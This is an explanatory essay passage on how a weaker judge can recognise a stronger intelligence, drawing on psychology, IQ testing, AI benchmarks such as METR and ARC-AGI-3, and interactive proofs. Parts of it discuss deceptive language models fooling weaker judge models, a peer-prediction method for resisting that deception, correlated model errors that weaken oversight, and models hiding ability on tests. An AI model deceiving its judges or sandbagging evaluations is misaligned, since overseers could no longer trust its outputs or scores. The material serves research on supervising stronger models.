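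These students learned to recognise right answers by learning to produce them, which is consistent with Socrates' conclusion that only a doctor can tell a doctor from a quack. They could do this because one short lesson covers all the card problems. No comparable lesson raises a judge's general intelligence to the level of a much more intelligent agent.

Dunning's later review, *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), applies the idea to judgements of other people. He argues that most people judging expertise have flawed expertise themselves, so they fail to recognise genius and superior ideas as well as their own incompetence. Organisations therefore have trouble identifying their best experts. Asking a large group may not help, because too few members may be able to tell which idea is best. Dunning calls the review selective, and it mostly covers work that builds on his own.

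### Whether the effect is an artefact

The finding that poor performers greatly overestimate themselves is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, and critics say it is largely a product of the statistics. If nobody in a class had any idea how well they did, and everyone guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate itself by 52.5 points, because its average is the 12.5th percentile. The top quarter, which averages the 87.5th, would underestimate itself by 22.5. The worst students would seem to misjudge themselves the most, even though they know as much about their own performance as the best students do.

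This is close to what Kruger and Dunning found. Fortune (2023) notes that their lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62% of the others, and their highest scorers 68%. Fortune objects that comparing people's ranks instead of their scores grossly exaggerates the error at the bottom. In the grammar test, for example, the weak students misjudged their rank by about 50 percentile points but their score by only 3.7 questions out of 20. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a blog essay, goes further and argues that Kruger and Dunning's chart in effect correlates a variable with itself. People's error is their self-estimate minus their score, so plotting the error against the score puts the score on both axes.

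Kruger and Dunning expected part of this objection. They agreed that people with extreme scores will nearly always have less extreme opinions of themselves, because self-estimates track scores imperfectly. They replied that if this were the whole explanation, the top quarter would have been as wrong as the bottom quarter. That reply fails because the imaginary class also has lopsided errors, which only requires everyone to rate themselves above average.

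The lesson on card problems gives them a better reply. Half of the students received the lesson after they had all taken the test, so low scores alone cannot explain why it made them so much better at spotting their mistakes. The objection also doesn't affect the marking experiment, which compares marks with true scores and doesn't use the markers' opinions of themselves. It therefore weakens the chart much more than it weakens the evidence about recognising ability in others. According to the encyclopedia article *Dunning–Kruger effect*, many critics accept that low performers tend to overestimate themselves, and dispute only the explanation that low performers lack the skill to notice.

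In the card experiment, the top quarter put their reasoning ability at the 76th percentile and the bottom quarter at the 55th. So the effect also doesn't mean that the least able are the most confident, though people often suppose it does.

### Knowing one's own level

People know their own level of intelligence only roughly, which makes it harder to recognise someone more intelligent. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024) combined 115 samples, totalling 36,833 people who had estimated their own intelligence and taken a test of it. The correlation between estimate and score was 0.30, and it was higher for numerical ability and among students. It did not depend on whether people rated themselves in the abstract or against a specific group, or on whether they made the estimate before or after the test.

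Acquaintances judge a person's intelligence about as accurately as the person does. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites research in which measured intelligence correlated at 0.32 with self-ratings and 0.29 with acquaintances' ratings.

These figures let us calculate roughly how well someone would make the comparison. Suppose that a judge's estimates of its own intelligence and of a target's each have a correlation of 0.3 with the truth, that the errors are independent, and that everything follows a bell curve. The judge would pick the more intelligent of the two about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the target were 30 IQ points ahead, the judge would notice about 67% of the time, because its estimates would show an average lead of only 9 points, which the errors can easily hide.

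A correlation also stays the same if everyone makes the same error, such as overrating themselves by 20 points. In the example, a judge that overrates itself by 7.5 points would notice the 30-point lead only about 53% of the time. So people's quick judgements of who is more intelligent are probably slightly better than chance, and a modest amount of vanity can make them useless. Knowing someone longer may help, but the figure for acquaintances suggests that it often doesn't help much.

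### Good plans and good luck

In *Attributed Intelligence*, Kryven (2018) studied what people look for when they judge intelligence. She showed participants short films of a cartoon mouse searching a maze for a treat. The treat was equally likely to be in any square the mouse had not yet seen, so a mouse that planned its search badly could, by luck, find the treat sooner than one that planned well.

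In the first experiment, twelve volunteers rated the mice from 1 to 5. They gave the mouse with the best plan about the same rating whether or not it was lucky, and rated it above a mouse that had made a lucky guess. In a second experiment with 30 people online, 19 judged by how well the mouse planned and 11 by how quickly it found the treat. Those 11 rated a lucky mouse about one and a half points higher than an unlucky one that had planned equally well.

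Further experiments suggested that the difference depends on the judge's own ability. Kryven found that people who were worse at planning routes through mazes were more likely to judge by the result. In *Plans or Outcomes* (2021), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues found that the weight people gave to plans and results correlated with their cognitive reflection, roughly the ability to stop and check a tempting first answer. They concluded that people judge by plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and otherwise fall back on results.

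The mazes were simple enough for many viewers to work out a good route themselves. Kryven notes that it is unclear how people would judge a mouse solving a problem they could not solve. They would have no good plan to compare with, and a better plan than theirs might look like aimless wandering. A judge may also mistake a superior agent's good move for a blunder if it assumes that the agent has the same information as itself. Viewers thought that mice which forgot where they had been were unintelligent, probably because the explored squares stayed visible on the screen and viewers assumed that the mice could see them too.

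Judging by results is therefore a sensible strategy for a weaker judge, but it takes many results. Suppose a good planner succeeds 60% of the time and a bad one 50%. If each tries once, there is a 30% chance that only the good planner succeeds, a 20% chance that only the bad one does, and a 50% chance that they tie. For the good planner to be ahead with 95% probability, each needs about 130 attempts. The judge must also be able to tell success from failure, which it can do when the target is looking for a treat but perhaps not when the target is governing a country.

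*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) is sometimes taken to show that people undervalue minds far above their own. It compared managers' intelligence with how others perceived their leadership. The sample was 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies, according to EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?*. The Psychologist reports that ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell, with the decline statistically clear above 128.

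Simonton had earlier predicted such a peak, arguing that a group has trouble understanding a leader whose intelligence is too far above its own. But the ratings were of leadership, and someone can think a manager brilliant and still find her hard to understand. Very intelligent managers may also actually lead less well. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether people recognise superior intelligence, but better evidence that a group choosing leaders by impression may pass over its most intelligent members even if it recognises them.

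### What a novice can go by

A judge that cannot follow an expert's reasoning can still look for indirect evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence.

The novice can start with the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's. The novice may be unable to check the premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating the same point. Goldman sees this as an indirect and risky sign, because someone can be good at debating without being right. Confidence is just as risky a sign. The John Templeton Foundation summarises experiments by Yuhan Han and Dunning in which experts in climate science, statistics and investment were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts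 were in theirs.

The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. This helps only if those experts reached their views at least partly independently. For example, if five advisers are each right 70% of the time and decide independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them just repeat the first, the majority will be right 70% of the time, the same as one adviser alone.

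Goldman's third kind of evidence is the two experts' reputation among other experts, including their degrees, licences and prizes. A novice who uses it relies on the judgement of whoever awarded these credentials. This works well in medicine, where the examiners are doctors, but less well for an agent more intelligent than any available examiner. Even then, the examiners may notice more than the novice does.

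A fourth kind is evidence of interests and biases. A patient with no medical knowledge can find out that a doctor owns shares in the company that makes the drug the doctor recommends. The novice should likewise discount what agents say about their own intelligence when those agents would gain from being believed.

The fifth kind of evidence is the experts' track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. A novice cannot predict an eclipse, but can go outside on the day and see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer predict many eclipses correctly has good reason to think the astronomer knows the subject, even without learning any astronomy. But a record in one field is evidence mainly about that field, and someone who predicts eclipses perfectly may have poor judgment about everything else.

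### When most of the judges are wrong

A group of judges can sometimes get the right answer even when most of its members are wrong. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular". One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to say yes, so "no" gets more votes than people predicted.

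The method can be applied to a judgement of intelligence. Suppose 100 people have met Anna and Ben and have to say who is more intelligent. Ben talks fluently and 65 people choose him. The other 35 notice that Anna's few remarks were much deeper, and choose her. Those who chose Ben think the matter obvious and predict that only 15% will choose Anna. Those who chose Anna realise that most people will fall for Ben's fluency, and predict 30%. The average prediction for Anna is

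0.65 × 15% + 0.35 × 30% = 20.25%

Anna got 35%, more than predicted, so the method chooses her over the majority's favourite. In tests on several kinds of question, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

The method works because the better informed know both the right answer and the common mistake, while the others know only the mistake. But the strong students in Kruger and Dunning's grammar experiment did not know how common mistakes were, and assumed that others had done about as well as they had. If Anna's 35 supporters make the same error and predict that 80% will choose her, the average prediction rises to 37.75%. Her actual share of 35% is below that, so the method wrongly chooses Ben. With these numbers, it fails whenever her supporters predict a share above about 72%.

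The method also needs some judges who can recognise the right answer. If Anna is so much more intelligent than the group that nobody notices the depth of her remarks, the votes and predictions will contain no information about that depth.

### Weak judges of strong language models

Developers of language models face this problem in practice, because they often use one model to judge another and the judge may be the weaker of the two. In the conversation tests of Mitropolsky and colleagues, some weak models could not rank the others at all. A weak judge may do better if it doesn't have to decide who is right. Peer prediction, a technique from economics, instead rewards an agent when its answer helps predict other agents' answers.

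Suppose a weak judge thinks there is a 25% chance that model B will give a particular answer to a hard question. It then reads model A's answer and raises this to 50%. If B does give that answer, A scores log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit. The judge only has to see that one answer makes the other more likely, and it can do this without knowing whether either is right, much as someone who knows no chemistry can notice that two chemists' reports agree. If A makes something up, its answer will usually not help predict B's, so A will score little or nothing. If A's answer misleads the judge about B, A's score can be negative.

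Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. When they simply asked a model to judge answers, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the gap grew. They also used it to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had learned to give false answers. The retrained model recovered most of its truthfulness, although the model calculating the rewards was about 60 times smaller.

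This is some of the best evidence that a weaker judge can get useful information from much stronger agents. It covers only whether their answers are honest and informative, which is one part of intelligence. It also depends on the agents not sharing mistakes or agreeing on the same lie, because a shared error makes answers predictable just as the truth does.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. A judge comparing several strong models may therefore have less independent evidence than it seems to, and if it grades their answers directly, it may favour the model most like itself.

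## Giving the other agent an intelligence test

Someone who goes by impressions picks the more intelligent of two people only slightly more often than chance. An intelligence test does much better, even when the person giving it is less intelligent than the person taking it. The tester needs the right answers but doesn't need to be able to work them out. The weaker students in Kruger and Dunning's study marked other people's grammar tests badly because they had only their own answers to go by. With an answer key, they could have marked every test correctly without knowing any more grammar.

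A test can be harder than any of its authors could manage under the same conditions, even though somebody has to write the answer key. Writing a question is often easier than answering it. For example, someone writing a number series can pick a rule, such as "double the last number and add three", and apply it to get 1, 5, 13, 29, 61. The person taking the test has to work out the rule from the numbers. An author can also spend a week on a question that others must answer in a minute, and several authors can each write questions about what they know best.

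The judge can take the test too. Both scores then come from the same questions and the same answer key, which avoids most of the trouble people have in knowing their own level. Suppose chance errors in each score have a standard deviation of 3 points, so that about two-thirds of scores fall within 3 points of the true score. The more intelligent of two people would then score higher 88% of the time if their true scores differed by 5 points, and practically always if they differed by 30. A judge going by impressions would notice a 30-point difference only about 67% of the time.

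### From marks to an IQ

MIT Technology Review (2015) describes an IQ test as a set of questions plus a database of other people's results. The authors of a test usually write more questions than they need and try them out. They drop questions that everybody or nobody gets right, and questions that people with high marks get wrong as often as people with low marks do. They then give the remaining questions to a norm sample, a large group that resembles the population. The sample's results turn a number of right answers into an IQ:

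IQ = 100 + 15 × (mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

Suppose the test has 60 questions, and the norm sample gets 40 right on average with a standard deviation of 8. Someone who gets 52 right has an IQ of 100 + 15 × 12 ÷ 8 = 122.5. Many test makers use rank instead, giving an IQ of 115 to anyone who does better than 84% of the sample. If the marks follow a bell curve, the two methods give the same IQ. Each age group needs its own norms, because a test for adults reveals little about a four-year-old.

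Early tests instead calculated IQ as mental age divided by actual age, times 100 (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*). A child of 12 who does as well as a typical child of 14 gets 14 ÷ 12 × 100 = 117. This looks more like an amount of intelligence than a rank does, but it stops working for adults, because a 40-year-old who does as well as a typical 80-year-old isn't necessarily brilliant.

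### The ceiling

In the example, someone who answers all 60 questions correctly gets an IQ of 137.5, which is the test's highest possible score, or ceiling. Two people who both score 137.5 may still differ greatly in ability.

Harder questions raise a test's ceiling only if the test's makers can find highly intelligent people to try them on. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 741 has an IQ above 145 and about 1 in 31,600 above 160. A norm sample of 2,200 would contain about three people above 145 and would have a 93% chance of containing nobody above 160. Separate norms for each age make the shortage worse. If the 2,200 people were split into eleven age groups of 200, about three-quarters of the groups would have nobody above 145.

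So probably nobody in the sample will get a question right if only people above 160 can answer it. In the results, it will look the same as a question with a mistake in its answer key. The test's writers may be sure that the question is sound, but they can't use the sample to show it or to work out how many points a right answer deserves.

Forecasts about machines sometimes mention an IQ of 1,000, but an IQ is a rank among people, and there aren't enough people for a rank that high. If the bell curve held that far, the most intelligent of the roughly eight billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the average, which would be the level of one person in about 10^784. The number doesn't describe an amount of intelligence either, because someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. A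 rank also hides the size of a lead. A motorcycle that entered a marathon would finish first, as the best runner would without it, and first place wouldn't show how much faster the motorcycle was.

The ceiling matters less if the judge only wants to know whether the target is more intelligent than itself. If the judge scores 110 and the target gets full marks, the judge can conclude that the target is more intelligent, provided the test measures both fairly. But it can't tell by how much, or which of two targets with full marks is more intelligent.

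### A short program with an average IQ

An intelligence test is much less likely to be a fair measure when the agent taking it isn't human. An IQ test covers only a few abilities. It is informative about people because those abilities correlate with many others in people, which may not be true of a machine.

Sanghi and Dowe showed this with a program of about 960 lines. It identified the type of question from keywords such as "number" and "sequence". For a number series, it tried a few common rules, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed number. To find letters that would complete two words, it searched a word list. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read. They had not programmed it to handle pictures and several other types of question, so they gave it the average score for guessing on these.

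The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. On eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck it scored between 95 and 112.5, so a judge who used only those tests would have concluded that it was slightly more intelligent than the average person. It did badly on tests that relied on language and general knowledge, and its lowest score was 59. A judge who gave it several kinds of test would have had a warning, because a gap of more than 50 points between two IQ tests would be extraordinary in a person.

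Sanghi and Dowe thought success at IQ tests was easy to automate because giving a test takes so little intelligence. The tester reads out questions with known answers and doesn't adapt them to the replies, whereas an intelligent questioner in a conversation can follow up a suspicious answer. Fixed questions with known answers let a weak judge score a stronger mind, but they also let a simple program pass for an intelligent one, which is a version of Plato's problem of the quack.

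In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving IQ tests to computers, starting with IBM's Watson, which had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He offered to have experts assemble new tests for it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the program, a student project that took a quarter of a semester, had already met part of the challenge. They agreed that experts could find questions that people pass and the program fails. But such questions would work like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They would separate people from the machines of the day, and the experts would have to replace them as machines improved.

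Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argued that norms make no sense for machines. People belong to a population with an average, but machines don't, because a programmer can write a program that behaves in any way a computer can, even one that fails all the easy questions and answers all the hard ones. The share of machines that get a question right therefore doesn't show how hard it is.

Human tests also don't measure abilities that nearly everyone taking them has, such as understanding the instructions. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that standard adult tests don't work even for children or people with disabilities. A nonhuman agent may therefore just as easily score too low as too high. Sanghi and Dowe expected an intelligent extraterrestrial to struggle with an IQ test in English.

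*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) goes too far in concluding that classical IQ tests are useless for measuring anything except people. The program got its score from two or three types of question. If a machine did equally well on hundreds of unrelated tests, it would be much less likely to be relying on a few tricks. The judge would have good evidence of broad ability, though it still couldn't express that ability as an IQ.

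### Calculating difficulty without people

If there is no suitable population to show how hard a question is, a tester might calculate the difficulty from the question itself. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado tried this in 1998 with the C-test, which asks people to continue series like those in IQ tests. They defined the difficulty of a series as roughly its Kolmogorov complexity, the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. Series that needed fewer than 7 instructions seemed trivial to them and those that needed more than 14 were very hard, so they used series that needed 7 to 14. People who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on ordinary IQ tests.

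A simplified calculation shows what such a number can mean. A programming language with ten instructions has ten million possible programs of 7 instructions and a hundred trillion of 14. An agent of any species that tried programs blindly would need about ten million times as many attempts for the harder series.

A tester could use this method to test beyond the range of both the norm sample and its own ability. It could have a computer write a random program of 20 instructions, print the program's output as a question, and keep the next term as the answer. The computer would also have to check that no shorter program produces the same series, since otherwise the question would be easier than the program's length suggests. This check soon becomes very slow, because each extra instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by ten.

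But the C-test failed in the same way as the IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that Sanghi's small program could score slightly better on it than people, and solved some of the series that were calculated to be difficult. The calculation gives the difficulty for an agent that starts from nothing, so a series that takes a long program to generate can be easy to continue if a programmer has already built in the right kind of rule.

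They concluded that a test for an unknown agent must be universal, meaning that it should work for people, animals, machines and groups of any of these, at any level of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed such a test in 2010, observing that a definition of intelligence doesn't automatically provide a way to measure it. No program can calculate the Legg–Hutter score, for example. In their approach, the tester gives the agent tasks of known difficulty and chooses each one based on how the agent has done so far. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) argues that the advantage of such tests is their principled measure of difficulty, which tests for people and animals lack.

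Early trials went badly because, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, some simple algorithms scored better than people on a varied set of unfamiliar, randomly generated tasks. One possible reason is that random tasks are mostly simple or patternless, so people can make little use of their strengths in planning, language and knowledge of the world.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo treated this result as a problem with the test, not as evidence that the algorithms were more intelligent than people. That was surely right, but they could reach this verdict only because they already knew that people were more intelligent. If a universal test one day ranks a new kind of agent above people, the testers won't already know which is more intelligent. They will have to decide whether the agent is superior or the test is faulty, and they won't be able to do so from the scores alone.

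### Tasks that take people days

Developers have since built systems with much broader abilities, and measuring them again involves both norms and ceilings. METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, measures language models by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is likely to succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

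METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

This has an advantage over IQ, because hours are an amount and not a rank. A model with a horizon of 4 hours can do tasks twice as long as one with a horizon of 2 hours. But the method needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose the longest tasks in the collection are 31 that take 12 hours each, and β is again 1. A model with a horizon of 48 hours would solve about 25 of them, and a model with a horizon of 96 hours about 28. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to luck, so the test would hardly distinguish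 the two models.

METR ran into this problem in 2026. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, still solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the true value could plausibly be between 5 and 66. In March METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to how it analysed them. Correcting one mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

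In November METR published a new version with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models would be able to finish tasks that take a working year about 20 months later. To norm such a task in the usual way, METR would have to pay several people to work on it for a year, and by the time they finished, newer models would be able to do longer tasks.

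Even unlimited money would not completely remove this ceiling. METR's scale rates tasks by how long people take to complete them, so it cannot include a task that no person can complete. It can show that a model does everything people can do, but not how far the model's abilities go beyond that.

The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. METR (2026) found horizons for mathematics fairly similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. A person who can program for hours doesn't have this trouble. Such differences are to be expected, because the horizon is measured in human working time, which is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

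Models also do less well in real jobs than on test tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

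The commentator Ramez Naam calls the gap enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that for 80% success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those that models manage at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a skilled person who is new to the project. Naam mentions estimates that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference wouldn't explain the whole gap, and much of the rest is probably due to test tasks having clear instructions and a definite right result, which real work often lacks.

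METR's update included some work of this less definite kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is evidence that models are weaker at work that takes judgement, but the designs had no answer key, so the staff had to rely on their own opinion of what was useful. An answer key lets a weak judge score a strong agent. Without one, the staff might have rejected a design that was better than they could appreciate.

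### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games, tests something closer to learning ability. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which made it, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before release, and people can solve all of them. Such a test is harder to pass with ready-made rules like those in Sanghi and Dowe's program, because the player doesn't know the games beforehand.

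ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in another, the "provider adapter". A harness is the software a language model needs to receive the state of the game and carry out its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. In the adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

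| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol had used the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

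Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they describe different agents. One is the model with its notes, and the other also has a working memory. A person would also score differently if they forgot their thoughts after every move and had only a notebook. A tester comparing models has good reason to give them all the same harness. A judge who wants to know what Astra could do as an opponent should look at the higher score, because an opponent will use whatever memory and tools it has.

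Astra also scores close to the maximum in the adapter, at 99.9%, which leaves little room for a better player to score higher. Move counts add some information. ARC Prize found that, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves on 96% of the levels than the median for people who completed them. So on these games it learns with less trial and error than a typical person, though this doesn't show how it compares with the best people. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-like general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

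A tester who had tried only the standard harness would have greatly underestimated Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect for Sol in July. If a target hasn't cheated or prepared for a particular test, its score is best read as the least it can do, because better software might raise the score and a target hiding its ability could raise it whenever it liked.

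## Setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find

A weak judge can mark a strong agent's work with an answer key, but somebody has to have found the answers first. Some problems need no key, because the judge can check a proposed answer that it could never have found. These problems provide the strongest argument against the claim that a weaker mind cannot recognise a stronger one.

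### Simpler machines and harder languages

One version of the claim comes from automata theory, which studies idealised machines with different kinds of memory. A language is a set of strings of symbols, and a machine recognises a language if it answers yes to every string in the set and no to all others. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that simpler machines can't recognise some languages that more complex machines can. He argues that people are like the simpler machines when compared with a superintelligence, and so will fail to understand some of its explanations.

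No finite automaton can recognise the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads each string once, from left to right. Suppose it has five states. There are six possible counts from zero to five a's, so at least two of them, say two and five, must leave it in the same state. It must then either accept both aabb and aaaaabb or reject both, although only aabb is in the language. The same argument applies to any fixed number of states. A machine that can also keep a pile of counters, adding one for each a and removing one for each b, gets every string right.

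Yampolskiy admits that people with unlimited time would be in the same class as the more powerful machines. He thinks they are weaker in practice, partly because they can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A bigger problem with comparing a judge to the automaton is that the automaton has to classify every string without help, whereas a judge can ask the target for an answer and check it. Yampolskiy also grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, though he thinks both could be beyond the smartest human.

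A finite automaton that reads its input once gains nothing from a helper's hints, even if the helper writes them between the input symbols, because it has too little memory to check that they are true. So help is only useful to a judge with some minimum ability, such as being able to write things down and reread them, which people can do with pencil and paper.

### Multiplying and factoring

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The numbers are 89,681 and 96,079, and anyone who can do long multiplication can check this in a few minutes. Finding them by trying one prime number after another takes more than 8,000 divisions. For a number with twice as many digits, the multiplication takes about four times as long, while the number of divisions can rise to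 several hundred million. Faster factoring methods exist, but the known ones for ordinary computers also slow down much more quickly than multiplication as the numbers get longer.

A judge that can't factor a large number can therefore recognise that another agent has done it. The judge has to choose the number, because a target that chose it could have started with the factors, as Jevons did, and knowing them would then be no evidence that it could factor anything. The judge can make the number by multiplying two large primes and keeping them secret. It should also limit the target's time and computing power, since otherwise the target may succeed only because it has a bigger computer.

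Mathematicians haven't proved that finding answers is fundamentally harder than checking them, which is the question of whether P equals NP. The gap may also be smaller than they had thought. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow any method must be at solving one standard problem whose answers are easy to check. But to test a particular target, a judge only needs a problem that the judge can't solve with the time and methods it has, not a theorem about every possible method.

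### Two graphs and a secret coin

With factoring, the target only has to give a short answer. Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to prove. In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. If they are isomorphic, the target can prove it by giving the renumbering, which the judge can check line by line. If they aren't, the target has no renumbering to show. Two graphs with 20 dots have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible renumberings, and ruling them all out at a million per second would take the judge about 77,000 years.

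In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the target to convince the judge by answering questions:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renumbers the dots of that graph at random and shows the result to the target.
3. The target says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new toss and a new renumbering each time.

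Suppose one graph is a ring of six dots and the other is two separate triangles. The judge shows the target the lines 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5 and 5–1. The target follows the lines, finds that they form a single ring, and correctly names the first graph. (Here the judge could do this too, but in a large graph the difference may be far too subtle for it to see.)

If the graphs were the same, the renumbered graph would be equally likely to have come from either, and even the most intelligent target could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. So if the target gets all 20 right, the judge can be almost certain that the graphs differ and that the target can tell them apart. A target whose method works 90% of the time would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time.

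A colour-blind person can test in the same way whether someone else can tell a red ball from a green one. He holds one in each hand, either swaps them behind his back or doesn't, and asks the other person whether he did. He can't see the difference, but he knows whether he swapped them. So, unlike the judge in the conversation tests of Mitropolsky and colleagues, he doesn't need an honest referee.

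The graph test matters mainly for what it proves about weak judges. It would be a poor intelligence test in practice because ordinary computer programs can compare most graphs quickly.

### What questioning can establish

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that this kind of questioning works for a very wide range of problems. His theorem is IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions on which a judge with limited time can be convinced of a true "yes" by questioning a target it doesn't trust. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The obvious proof would give a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves, which on a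 large board is far more than the judge has time to read.

Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan for checking a long sum without adding it up. A small example shows how it works. Take the formula

g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y

The target claims that the four values g takes when x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 10. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true, but suppose the judge doesn't want to add them.

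The judge first asks for a formula in x for the sum of g(x, y) over the two values of y. The target sends 4x + 3. The judge puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 7, and checks that they add up to 10. It then picks a random number for x, say 5, for which the formula gives 23. To justify 23, the target sends 13y + 5 as the formula for g(5, y). The judge puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 and 18, which add up to 23. It then picks a random number for y, say 4, for which this formula gives 57. The judge works out g(5, 4) itself, also gets 57, and accepts the claim.

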